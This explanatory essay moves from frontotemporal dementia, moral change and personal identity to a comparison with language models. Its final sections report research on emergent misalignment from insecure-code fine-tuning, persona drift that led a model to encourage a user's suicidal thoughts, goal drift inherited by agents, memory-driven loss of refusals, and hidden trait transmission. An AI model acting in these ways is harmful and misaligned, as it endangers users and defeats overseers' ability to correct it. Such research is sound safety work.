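In *Case report*, Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024) describe a man in his mid-forties who had worked for one company in Switzerland for more than twenty years, had three children and was president of a sports club. He had no criminal record. In 2019 he became irritable and distant, sent his children insulting messages and lost interest in his work. His wife filed for divorce, and his employer dismissed him.

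A month later he began to blackmail a former business associate by email, demanding several thousand Swiss francs and threatening to report the associate to the police for illegal activities. He also made sexual advances by email to a woman in the sports club. Doctors at first suspected a psychotic illness, and a radiologist saw nothing worrying in his brain scan. The doctors diagnosed bvFTD ten months after the offences, after a second look at the scan showed mild shrinkage of the right frontal lobe.

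He told the forensic psychiatrists that he had known his actions were illegal but had preferred the short-term gain to worrying about the legal consequences. He had written a letter of apology to one victim and accepted that her complaint was justified. The blackmail supports his claim that he knew his actions were illegal, because he evidently understood that the threat could work only if the associate feared the police.

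Under Swiss law, a person is not criminally responsible if a severe mental disorder made him unable to appreciate that his act was wrong or to act on that appreciation. The psychiatrists found him not responsible. They thought he was fully aware of the risks but could not hold himself back, mainly because emotional blunting had made him indifferent to them.

This conclusion describes a failure of control, but the reason for it is a loss of feeling. The legal test is whether he knew and whether he could stop. He knew, and somebody who writes threatening emails has plenty of chances to stop. A critic could say that he chose not to, and that courts regularly convict healthy people who don't care about their victims. The psychiatrists could reply that only reasons that matter to a person can hold him back, and that an illness had stopped these reasons from mattering to him. This reply is persuasive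 because he had behaved well for decades and changed within a year. It would be harder to use for a man who had always been callous.

His account of what he knew may be unreliable because he gave it about a year after the offences, when he also had memory problems and delusions. Two years after the offences, he could no longer hold a proper conversation or use a computer. The psychiatrists judged him unlikely to offend again, since he had committed the offences by email.

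### Is a value that no longer moves someone still a value?

The Swiss man could state the rule against blackmail, so he still knew it, but that doesn't show he still valued honesty. Philosophers called motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. They would say that he only knew what other people call wrong. Their opponents think that a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and feel nothing. They could accept that he believed blackmail was wrong, but would say that this belief is not enough to value honesty.

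Motivation alone is also a poor test of whether someone holds a value. A woman with severe depression may feel nothing when her children come home from school, and may not get up to make their tea, but few people would say that she had stopped valuing them. She is usually distressed by her lack of feeling and motivation, and badly wants to feel as she used to, because her children still matter to her.

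Jaworska's test, whether a person would think it a mistake to stop caring, explains the difference. The depressed woman passes it and the Swiss man apparently did not, since the psychiatrists reported that he was almost completely unaware of his condition and indifferent to the risks. His letter of apology is some evidence that he did pass, but he may have felt no real regret and only known that people who do such things ought to apologise.

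By this standard, many people with bvFTD have lost some of their values while keeping the knowledge that goes with them. But the loss may be partial. If Van den Stock's team is right that at first only weak emotional signals fail to register, a patient may ignore his wife's tiredness and still be horrified by a violent attack on her. He would still value her, but it would take a much stronger signal to make him act on it. If Chiong's team is right, a relative might sometimes supply the missing prompt by telling him plainly what is wrong and what he should do.

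That doesn't always work. The retired travel agent's son told him plainly that his wife needed to go to hospital, and he still put his seedlings first. This was a single afternoon, and he may have misjudged how ill she was. But his son had told him what he needed to know, and he only had to care about it more than about the seedlings.

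## Does losing memory or losing morality make someone seem a different person?

Relatives sometimes describe these illnesses as the loss of a person. The wife of one man with frontotemporal dementia said it was as if someone else had crawled into his skin. A philosophical tradition going back to Locke ties being the same person to memory, so one might expect families to say such things mainly about people who have forgotten their past.

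To test this, the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients, recruited through notices in online support groups (*Neurodegeneration and Identity*, 2015). Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The ALS patients served as a comparison group, since that disease mainly affects movement. About three-quarters of the respondents were describing a husband, wife or partner, and 79% saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

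Respondents rated the severity of symptoms such as memory loss and trouble with language, and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. Using an earlier survey, Strohminger and Nichols picked out the 15 traits that people connect most with morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 they connect least with it, such as curiosity, humour and energy. Respondents also answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed the same person.

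| Question (average answer) | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

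People with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed to their families, followed by people with Alzheimer's disease and then ALS, although the three illnesses interfered with daily life about equally. The gap between frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease was modest, at 0.45 of a standard deviation. In a random pair of patients, one with each disease, the one with frontotemporal dementia would seem more changed only about 62% of the time. The gap between Alzheimer's disease and ALS was more than twice as large. So people with Alzheimer's disease, which is best known for destroying memory, had also come to seem very different, and the averages don't explain why.

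### Separating moral change from memory loss

Some people with Alzheimer's disease become spiteful as well as forgetful, while others remain kind. To separate these changes, Strohminger and Nichols used structural equation modelling. They treated a relative's answers about the 15 moral traits as imperfect measures of one quantity, the amount of moral change, much as a teacher might use several test marks to estimate a pupil's ability in maths. They did the same with the 15 other traits and with the four questions about identity. The model then estimated how well each kind of change predicted a change in identity when the others were held constant.

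Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, so if two patients are alike on the other predictors but one has changed morally by one standard deviation more, the model predicts that he will seem 0.73 of a standard deviation more changed as a person. The corresponding coefficient was 0.15 for loss of language, −0.03 for memory loss, and close to zero for the 15 less moral traits, depression and length of illness. Together, the predictors accounted for 65% of the differences in how changed the patients seemed.

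Strohminger and Nichols then analysed the people with frontotemporal dementia separately, measuring moral change by symptoms instead of traits. The coefficient for their combined measure of antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy, loss of restraint and apathy was 0.80. Memory loss again made no reliable difference to how much someone seemed a different person. Apathy is an odd thing to count as moral, since someone who becomes inactive has not necessarily become dishonest or unkind, but the result was the same when the researchers used the 15 moral traits.

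The patients who had changed most morally also had the worst relationships with the respondents. Once Strohminger and Nichols controlled for whether the patient seemed the same person, moral change no longer predicted how far the relationship had deteriorated. They conclude that moral change damages relationships by making the patient seem like someone else. They also tested a model with the reverse order, in which a failing relationship makes the patient seem like someone else, and found weaker links. But they measured everything at once, and comparing the two models is a poor way to tell which change came first. A wife whose husband has stopped being affectionate might come to see him as a stranger because the marriage has already gone wrong.

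### How firm is the result for memory?

Strohminger and Nichols write that amnesia had no measurable effect on whether someone seemed the same person. Across all 248 patients, the p-value of .627 implies a plausible range of roughly −0.14 to 0.09 for the effect, so a large effect is unlikely, at least for memory loss as they measured it.

The result for Alzheimer's disease alone is much less clear. The coefficient for moral change was 0.52 (the paper's text gives 0.56), and the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, with a p-value of .097. That p-value misses the usual .05 threshold, but the plausible range for the memory coefficient runs from about −0.05 to 0.6, so memory loss might not matter at all, or it might matter about as much as moral change. The study's 114 patients are too few to distinguish these possibilities, and the paper gives 200 as the usual minimum for this kind of model.

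The difference between −0.03 and 0.28 may come partly from how the researchers measured memory. In the model of all the patients, they used a single rating for memory loss but combined 15 ratings for moral change. Error in a single rating usually pulls its coefficient towards zero, and the method can correct for error only when it has several questions about the same thing. For Alzheimer's disease, the researchers combined five questions about memory, and the coefficient was much larger. When they entered those questions as separate predictors, none predicted identity change, but this is weak evidence against an effect, because questions that overlap so much divide any effect between them.

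Memory loss could also matter indirectly, because forgetting can look like not caring. A daughter whose father forgets her birthday may rate him as less loyal than he used to be and feel that she no longer knows him. In the model, this would appear as an effect of moral change, although forgetting caused it.

Lewis and Riley (2021), in *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced*, also found no link with memory. They asked 35 people caring for a husband, wife or partner with dementia whether the relationship still felt like the one they had before. Carers felt less continuity when the patient behaved aggressively or disruptively or needed more help with everyday tasks, but not when memory and concentration were worse. However, the memory questions agreed poorly with one another, and with 35 people the study could reliably detect only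 large correlations. One patient depended on their partner for almost everything, but the partner felt as much continuity as the typical carer in the study.

The two studies are good evidence that moral change matters a great deal to families, but weaker evidence that memory loss matters little, because neither included a group of people with dense amnesia and little else wrong. They therefore can't show how H.M. or K.C. would have seemed to people who had known them before.

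### What the relatives' answers measure

In the 2015 survey, the same person judged, in one sitting, how much a patient's honesty had changed and whether he ever seemed a stranger. The survey did not measure anyone's moral conduct. Someone who feels that she lives with a stranger may also rate him lower on honesty, gratitude and compassion, which would inflate the 0.73. Lewis and Riley raise the same possibility about the carers in their study. Asking one relative to rate the patient's traits and another to answer the questions about identity would reduce the problem.

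Carers also differ in how they interpret the same behaviour. *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, a review of interview studies, reports that some carers could not separate the patient's personality from the symptoms. Some came to dislike the patient, whom they saw as manipulative, rude or selfish. If a man asks for his lunch again half an hour after eating it, one daughter may think he has forgotten, and another that he is being difficult.

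Even perfectly accurate ratings would not show where a person's values are stored or whether he still has them. A wife can judge whether her husband is the same person "underneath" only from what he says and does, and he might act the same way whether he has stopped caring about her or still cares but his illness keeps him from noticing her distress.

### Jim's transplant and other thought experiments

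The survey followed five experiments in which healthy people judged imaginary changes. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 people about Jim, an accountant who has a partial brain transplant after a car crash. In each version Jim then loses something different, or nothing, but otherwise thinks and acts as before. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

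The other four experiments concerned a pill that removes one trait, a soul that moves to a new body, reincarnation, and a friend met again after 40 years. Moral traits mattered most in all four. With the pill, for example, people thought that removing a moral trait would change someone by 61% on average, compared with 39% for a memory. The ratings for memories varied widely, with 53% for losing cherished memories of time with one's parents and 22% for losing memories of commuting to work.

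Memory also mattered in these experiments. Losing his memories made Jim seem clearly less like Jim, though losing his conscience did so more. One participant reasoned that if Jim forgot everything he had learned while growing up, he would have a different character and so be a different person. In the story, Jim still acted as before, but the participant evidently found it hard to believe that character could survive without memory. Cases such as D.A., whose warmth outlasted his memories, suggest that it sometimes can.

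A rival explanation is that morality matters because people believe many other things about a person depend on it. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity* reports that people see some features of a person as causes of others, and that a change to a more central feature disrupts identity more. For example, losing one's honesty might seem to affect one's friendships, marriage and job, while losing one's taste for jazz might seem to affect little else.

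### Does anyone mean it literally?

Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual, from similarity. Identical twins may be alike in every way but are still two people, and a man may be very unlike his younger self but still be the same individual. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many experiments on personal identity fail to separate numerical identity from similarity. On their view, people who say that someone is "not the same person" mean that he has changed a great deal, not that he has ceased to exist and somebody else has taken his place.

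De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity can't explain how people judge moral change. People tend to say that a kind man who becomes cruel is no longer the same person, but that a cruel man who becomes kind still is, although he has changed just as much. The paper explains this by a common belief that everyone has a good "true self", which moral improvement brings out and moral decline destroys. De Freitas and colleagues also think families mean it when they say a relative is no longer the same person. After an iron rod went through the skull of the railway worker Phineas Gage in 1848, people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", and De Freitas and colleagues think these people really felt that the man they had known was gone.

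Starmans and Bloom accept that people judge improvement and decline differently, and accept the explanation for it. But in their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, they argue that even if kindness were the most important thing about Bob, he could lose it without ceasing to exist. People also say "I'm not myself today" without meaning it literally. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the patient a new legal identity, but nobody does this for a man who has turned nasty. The philosopher Joshua Knobe similarly notes in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that no bank would refuse to let Gage withdraw his money on the grounds that he wasn't Gage.

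Later experiments mostly support Starmans and Bloom. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) repeated an experiment based on Gage, in which an accident makes a kind man cruel or a cruel man kind. As before, participants were more inclined to say the original man no longer existed if he had become cruel. But they were also asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two characters who argue about the case. About 92% said one, whichever way he had changed.

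They then retold the story of Jim's transplant to a new group. The table gives the results for the 171 people in the final analysis.

| Jim after the operation | Disagreement that he is "still Jim" (1 to 7) | Participants who counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.93 | 86.0% |
| No memories | 2.73 | 90.9% |
| No moral conscience | 3.22 | 93.2% |

People were less sure that the man was "still Jim" when he had lost something important, but the loss had no reliable effect on how many people they counted. The difference between losing memories and losing conscience was in the same direction as in 2014, but smaller and not statistically significant. Even when the man had lost his conscience, people on average leaned toward agreeing that he was still Jim.

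Counting people may be too blunt a test, since someone might count one man simply because the story follows one body. *Not the same same* (2022) partly answers this worry with a different method. Its four experiments, with 2,446 participants, used everyday objects to teach people the difference between similarity and identity, then asked which of the two had changed in stories about a person. For the kinds of personal change in earlier research, people's answers fitted similarity. When someone's whole brain had been replaced with another person's, most people said that identity had changed. People can therefore recognise a change of identity in these stories, but they don't usually see one in a change of character.

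Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020, *The moral self and moral duties*) defended the original research by asking about duties. People have duties to their own mother that they don't have to a stranger, and those duties remain if she dyes her hair. If moral change only made her less similar to her old self, it should not affect these duties. Participants imagined that a scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that only one of the two could live. When both had lost their moral conscience, 23% of participants chose to save neither, compared with 5% when both had lost their memories and 7% when neither had changed.

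This result only weakly supports the literal reading, because duties to someone can depend on how that person behaves as well as on who they are. A woman may decide that she owes less to a husband who has become cruel without doubting that he is the man she married. The result also did not recur in a second experiment, which asked whom participants would care for at home. In that experiment, losing one's conscience disrupted identity no more than losing one's memories or not changing at all.

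Everett and colleagues have a better argument from philosophy. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is how strongly a person's memories, intentions, beliefs and character connect with those of his earlier self, which is a matter of degree. On that view, similarity is part of what makes survival matter, so it may be impossible to separate similarity sharply from identity. But Parfit's claim is about what people ought to care about, and it doesn't show that ordinary people believe a man stops existing when he becomes cruel.

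The similarity reading is good enough for understanding bvFTD. A wife who says her husband has become a different person can know he is the same man and still be reporting an important change in how he treats her. But given the finding that people judge improvement and decline differently, Bruce Miller's patient who changed from tight-fisted to easy-going might have seemed more himself to his family, even if the disease had changed his values as much as it changes those of a man who becomes cold.

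### The patient's own view

In *Do You Remember Who You Are?*, Gligorov and Langston (2021) draw practical conclusions from the survey of families for patients whose wishes no longer fit their earlier values. They suggest that before following an advance directive, a record of the medical care someone would want, a doctor could ask whether the patient is still similar enough to the person who wrote it. They argue that people with bvFTD are more likely to lose their sense of self than people with Alzheimer's disease, because continuity of self depends mainly on keeping widely shared moral beliefs, such as that murder is wrong.

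Strohminger and Nichols questioned families rather than patients, and patients may see themselves quite differently. The people with bvFTD in Katherine Rankin's study described themselves as hardly changed. Many people with bvFTD also still know moral rules, so they would pass a test that asked only about moral beliefs.

Memory loss may also matter more to the person who has it than to anyone else. Strohminger and Nichols suggested in 2014 that someone who lost all memory of his life might feel adrift, while his friends still saw most of what they had liked in him. Everett and colleagues report that later experiments found moral change more disruptive than memory loss, whether people imagined it happening to themselves, a friend or a stranger. But the participants were healthy people guessing how they would feel. Clive Wearing's diaries are better evidence of how disorienting memory loss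 can be, even for a man who still loved his wife.

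## How far does the comparison with a neural network's weights hold?

Clive Wearing forgot his wife's visits within minutes, yet greeted her with joy every time she came back. A theory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 helps to explain how an attachment can outlast memories of the events that formed it. In this theory, the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores each event quickly and keeps it separate from similar ones. The cortex changes the connections between its neurons slowly, over many events, and so picks up what those events have in common. The theory drew on artificial neural networks, which also learn through small changes to the strength of their connections, or weights.

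### Fast and slow learning in the brain

A network that learns quickly tends to overwrite what it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic interference. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* gives the example of a network trained to recognise spoken words. If someone then teaches it only one new word, the rapid changes to its weights spoil its recognition of other words that depend on the same weights.

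In McClelland's theory, the brain avoids the problem because the hippocampus stores the new event and replays it among older ones, and the cortex adjusts a little with each replay. Replay of this kind does occur. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how cells in a resting animal's hippocampus repeat, at higher speed, patterns of activity from when it was moving around.

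A small calculation shows how a disposition can survive the loss of the events that taught it. Let a girl's readiness to comfort a crying child be a single number, w, which her cortex stores and which runs from 0 (never) to 1 (always). It starts at 0. Each time she comforts someone and it goes well, w moves a tenth of the way towards 1:

w ← w + 0.1 × (1 − w)

After one such occasion w is 0.10, after two it is 0.19, and after twenty it is 0.88. Her hippocampus has also stored each of the twenty occasions separately, with its names and places. If an illness then destroys her hippocampus, she can't recall any of them, but w is still 0.88. She will probably go over to the next crying child she sees, even one she has never met.

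Slow learning also limits how much a single bad experience changes her. If a child pushes her away, w moves a tenth of the way back towards 0, to 0.79. With a learning rate of nine-tenths, the same push would cut w to 0.09.

The same calculation suggests that amnesia slows later changes in character, whether for better or worse. Suppose a healthy hippocampus replays the push four times overnight, so that the cortex adjusts five times in all. Then w falls from 0.88 to 0.52. Without the hippocampus there is no replay, and w falls only to 0.79. Real patients do seem to learn more slowly. According to *No evidence that 'fast-mapping' benefits novel learning in healthy Older adults*, some people with amnesia can learn new associations that connect with things they knew before, but they take longer than healthy people.

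The calculation can't explain why Croft's patients with hippocampal damage changed their opinions of strangers more than anyone else after a single act, though those were judgments of something they had just read rather than long-standing dispositions. The theory has also changed since 1995. People can pick up general patterns within minutes, and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* reviews evidence that the hippocampus does some of this learning. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* goes further and argues that there is not enough evidence for two memory systems that differ in speed and stability.

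*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* proposes a revision that fits the amnesic patients well, in which the cortex takes over memories only when doing so helps with new situations. The memory of a particular afternoon may always depend on the hippocampus, while the cortex learns what that afternoon has in common with many others. That would explain why K.C. lost every event of his life, however old, but kept most of his general knowledge.

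### Weights, context and saved notes

A language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Its developers first adjust its weights, often billions of numbers, by training it on an enormous quantity of writing. They then train it further on examples and feedback that make it behave like a helpful assistant. After that they usually leave the weights alone, and every user gets the same ones.

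During a conversation the model also has a context, which is the text of the developer's instructions, the user's messages and its own replies so far. The context affects every answer but does not change the weights. The next conversation starts from the same weights without that text.

Many systems now add saved notes. An agent, which is a language model that takes actions over many steps, may write down what it did and what its user prefers, then read these notes back into its context later. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that they exist because language models are otherwise stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

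The weights are the closest counterpart to the slowly changing cortex, and the notes resemble the diaries that Wearing filled. The context is more like what a patient can keep in mind during a conversation. The hippocampus has no clear counterpart, because nothing routinely replays the day's conversations into the weights. Developers can save conversations and train on them later, but a company has to decide to do that, whereas the brain replays the day's experiences every night.

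### Changing the weights

If a model's conduct depends mainly on its weights, retraining should be able to change its conduct without changing its knowledge, as bvFTD sometimes seems to do. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, first published in 2025) did roughly this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none before the training. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

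In two control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. A programmer who secretly leaves a security hole in a customer's software is untrustworthy, and a network that learns to write like that programmer may also pick up other things that untrustworthy people write.

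The evidence that abilities survive is fairly good. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training with four models and had GPT-4o score their answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better alignment. They also gave the models 228 questions from a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Alignment before | After secure code | After insecure code |
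|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge after training on the insecure code. But the test has only twelve moral questions, across three subjects, which is too few to tell whether the models still knew right from wrong, as Mendez's patients did.

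Other work suggests that the effect is less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, mostly large ones. Stopping the training early avoided it in 71% of cases. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would be a simple fix, because misalignment and skill at the task did not separate clearly in the model they followed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that two retrained models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in quite different ways.

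Researchers also disagree about whether the training changes anything like a character. Su, Zhou and colleagues think it does, in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained two small models either on answers written in the voice of an evil character or on advice that was merely wrong. The evil answers made the models much more malicious but barely changed their knowledge, while the wrong advice reduced their knowledge and made them hardly malicious. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI found that wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and that subtle errors did so slightly more than obvious ones. Model size may explain the difference, since larger models seem more susceptible.

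In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that character is the right way to describe emergent misalignment. They could largely predict a model's bad answers from how close the question was to the training data in the original model's representations (the average rank correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73). Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that questions formatted like the training examples drew more misaligned answers. But a pattern that spreads by similarity could still be a disposition. Boswell, for example, learned to approach a kind member of staff, and he might well have been readier to approach someone who looked like her.

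Costa and Vicente's findings suggest that training on insecure code damages a model's general ability to portray characters, as well as giving it a new disposition. They asked models to fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before the training and 48% after training on secure code. It also gave less consistent answers when asked to play the same person again.

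### Drift within one conversation

The context can change how a model behaves even though the weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of activity in three models that distinguishes the usual assistant from the other characters a model can play. They tracked it through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The pattern stayed near its usual level when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. Answers were more often harmful when the pattern was far from its usual level. In one conversation, a model ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

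The content of the latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. This looks more like a person whose manner depends on the company they are in than one whose character is slowly wearing away, although the latest message itself depended on the conversation before it.

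Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found a shift in coding work too, where Lu's models had been steady. They took 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents, copied the context at various points, and asked models unrelated questions after the copied context, such as what their favourite programming language was. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might choose Python and explain why. In one long session, the answers of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, from their answers after meaningless text of the same length.

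Having a favourite programming language is a matter of manners rather than morals, so these results provide little evidence about values. Their size also depends on which model is judging, and across all 57 sessions the five judge models disagreed even on the direction of the average change. The timing is more informative, because the shift appeared early in a session and did not keep growing. Compaction, which replaces most of the context with a summary to save space, made almost no difference (an average change of −0.03 over 169 occasions).

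A reminder of about 78 word fragments restored the usual answers almost completely. This is less impressive because the reminder described the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, which is most of the answer to the question about programming languages.

Goal drift has more serious consequences. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had agents run a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and stakeholders urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. Most models from 2025 kept to the goal for all 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. When the researchers had newer models continue from the record of GPT-4o-mini's first 30 steps, several continued its drift. Some apparently identified the right goal but still failed to follow it well. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in every version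 of the stock-trading test.

An agent that takes over another's records is in much the same position as the judge in Malaysia, who woke to a life that resulted from decisions she couldn't remember. She could ask whether she still agreed with the reasons for those decisions. Several of the trading agents did something less demanding and continued the pattern they found in the records.

### Drift through saved notes

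Notes let such effects last from one run to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers let a coding agent build up strategies from its own past work, without changing its weights, and then gave it harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stored personal preferences also changed the settings that agents chose for unrelated tasks, in every model tested.

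In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite a description of their own values. They placed 25 agents with different personalities, from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent kept a fixed copy of its original description and a second copy that it could edit after reflecting on its saved memories. Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral rules for themselves, 27 of which were about not deceiving themselves. One agent that had described itself as cautious added that it would not lie to itself by calling its fear caution.

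In a separate test, agents with a lower threshold for reflection revised their descriptions more often. Within 40 steps, five of the 25 had done so at the lowest threshold, compared with two at the middle threshold and one at the highest. These counts are small and come from single runs of one model. Ng and colleagues also note that a new rule in a description does not show that the agent acts differently. Similarly, when people with bvFTD named kindness as the value they tried to live by, this did not show that they acted kindly.

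Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, examined whether restoring the description undoes the change. The agent began with a description that emphasised caution. Tallam replaced it with one that emphasised quick, decisive answers, and let the agent save notes on users who liked such answers. Another model then scored how decisive the agent was on five risky tasks, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract. The original agent scored 2.0 and the edited one 7.0. When Tallam put the original description back but kept the notes, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was therefore

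(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift remained after the description was repaired. This is one small experiment with one model, and its meaning is open to question, since an assistant whose notes record that users like quick answers might reasonably give quick answers. Still, it shows that checking an agent's stated values is a poor way to tell whether its conduct has returned to normal. Deleting the notes as well would have restored the original score, but only because the agent would then have been identical to the one Tallam started with.

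### Where the comparison breaks down

Retraining a model on insecure code is a poor imitation of bvFTD, because the disease kills neurons that nobody can replace, whereas retraining changes weights that can be changed again. The OpenAI team found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well on the usual tests. No training could do the same for the man in Switzerland who blackmailed his associate. A closer imitation of the disease would be to delete part of a trained network and see which abilities it lost first.

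Retraining helps with one puzzle about bvFTD, whether a value has gone or has only stopped having an effect. Misaligned models recover so quickly when retrained that much of their earlier disposition had probably survived. Misalignment can also survive retraining. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model passed the standard test almost perfectly, but when the instructions mentioned coding, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions at a substantial rate. A network can therefore keep a disposition that shows only in certain circumstances. The same may not be true of a patient's lost kindness, because his damaged tissue may no longer hold anything to bring out.

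Amnesia also differs from an emptied context in that people with amnesia keep changing. Boswell came to prefer the person who had been kind to him, Feinstein's patients stayed sad after they had forgotten the film, and K.C. became quieter than he had been and knew it. Once its context is cleared, a model with fixed weights starts the next conversation exactly as it started the last one, whether the last user was kind or cruel, although its answers may still vary because each word is chosen partly by chance. Clearing the context is therefore a much more complete form of forgetting than any patient's, and it gives a model a stability that K.C. did not have.

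Training can also write a disposition into the weights without any episode that a person could recognise as its cause. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce sequences of numbers and removed any number with a sinister association, such as 666. A second model trained on what was left could become misaligned too. A bystander could have seen the pinprick that made Claparède's patient reluctant to shake hands, but someone reading these number sequences would find nothing to object to.

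### What erasing episodes can do about drift

Erasing episodes helps only with changes that depend on them, so the effect of a reset depends on where the change is.

| Source of the change | After clearing the context | After deleting the notes too |
|---|---|---|
| A long or upsetting conversation | Gone | Gone |
| Notes from earlier work | Returns when the agent rereads them | Gone |
| Retraining | Remains | Remains |

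Even a change that a reset removes may soon come back. If the latest message matters most, as Lu and colleagues found, then a model that drifts with one distressed user will probably drift with the next. Ding and colleagues' finding that the shift comes early in a session also suggests this. Clearing the context does not remove such a weakness, because it is in the weights and the conversation only exposes it.

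Resets also have drawbacks. *From Storage to Experience* reports that agents tend to lose track of the overall goal while working on individual steps, and that a saved statement of the goal reduces this. An agent without notes will repeat a mistake someone corrected yesterday, much as the grandfather with dementia might ask for the truck again. DeChant (2025) points out in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that records of an agent's past actions can help people monitor and control it, although he expects them to bring new risks too.

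*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a stored preference can drift when a system repeatedly summarises its notes, because each summary loses something. "Prefers not to fly" might become "avoids flying" and then "never flies". The paper's implied remedy is to keep an original that nobody rewrites and compare the latest summary with it. For goals and values, the comparison should include conduct, since Tallam's agent still behaved differently after it got its original description back. A developer could give the same hard decisions to an agent with its notes and to a fresh copy without them. If the two chose differently, the notes would be the cause. If both chose badly, deleting the notes would not help, and the developer would have to retrain the model.
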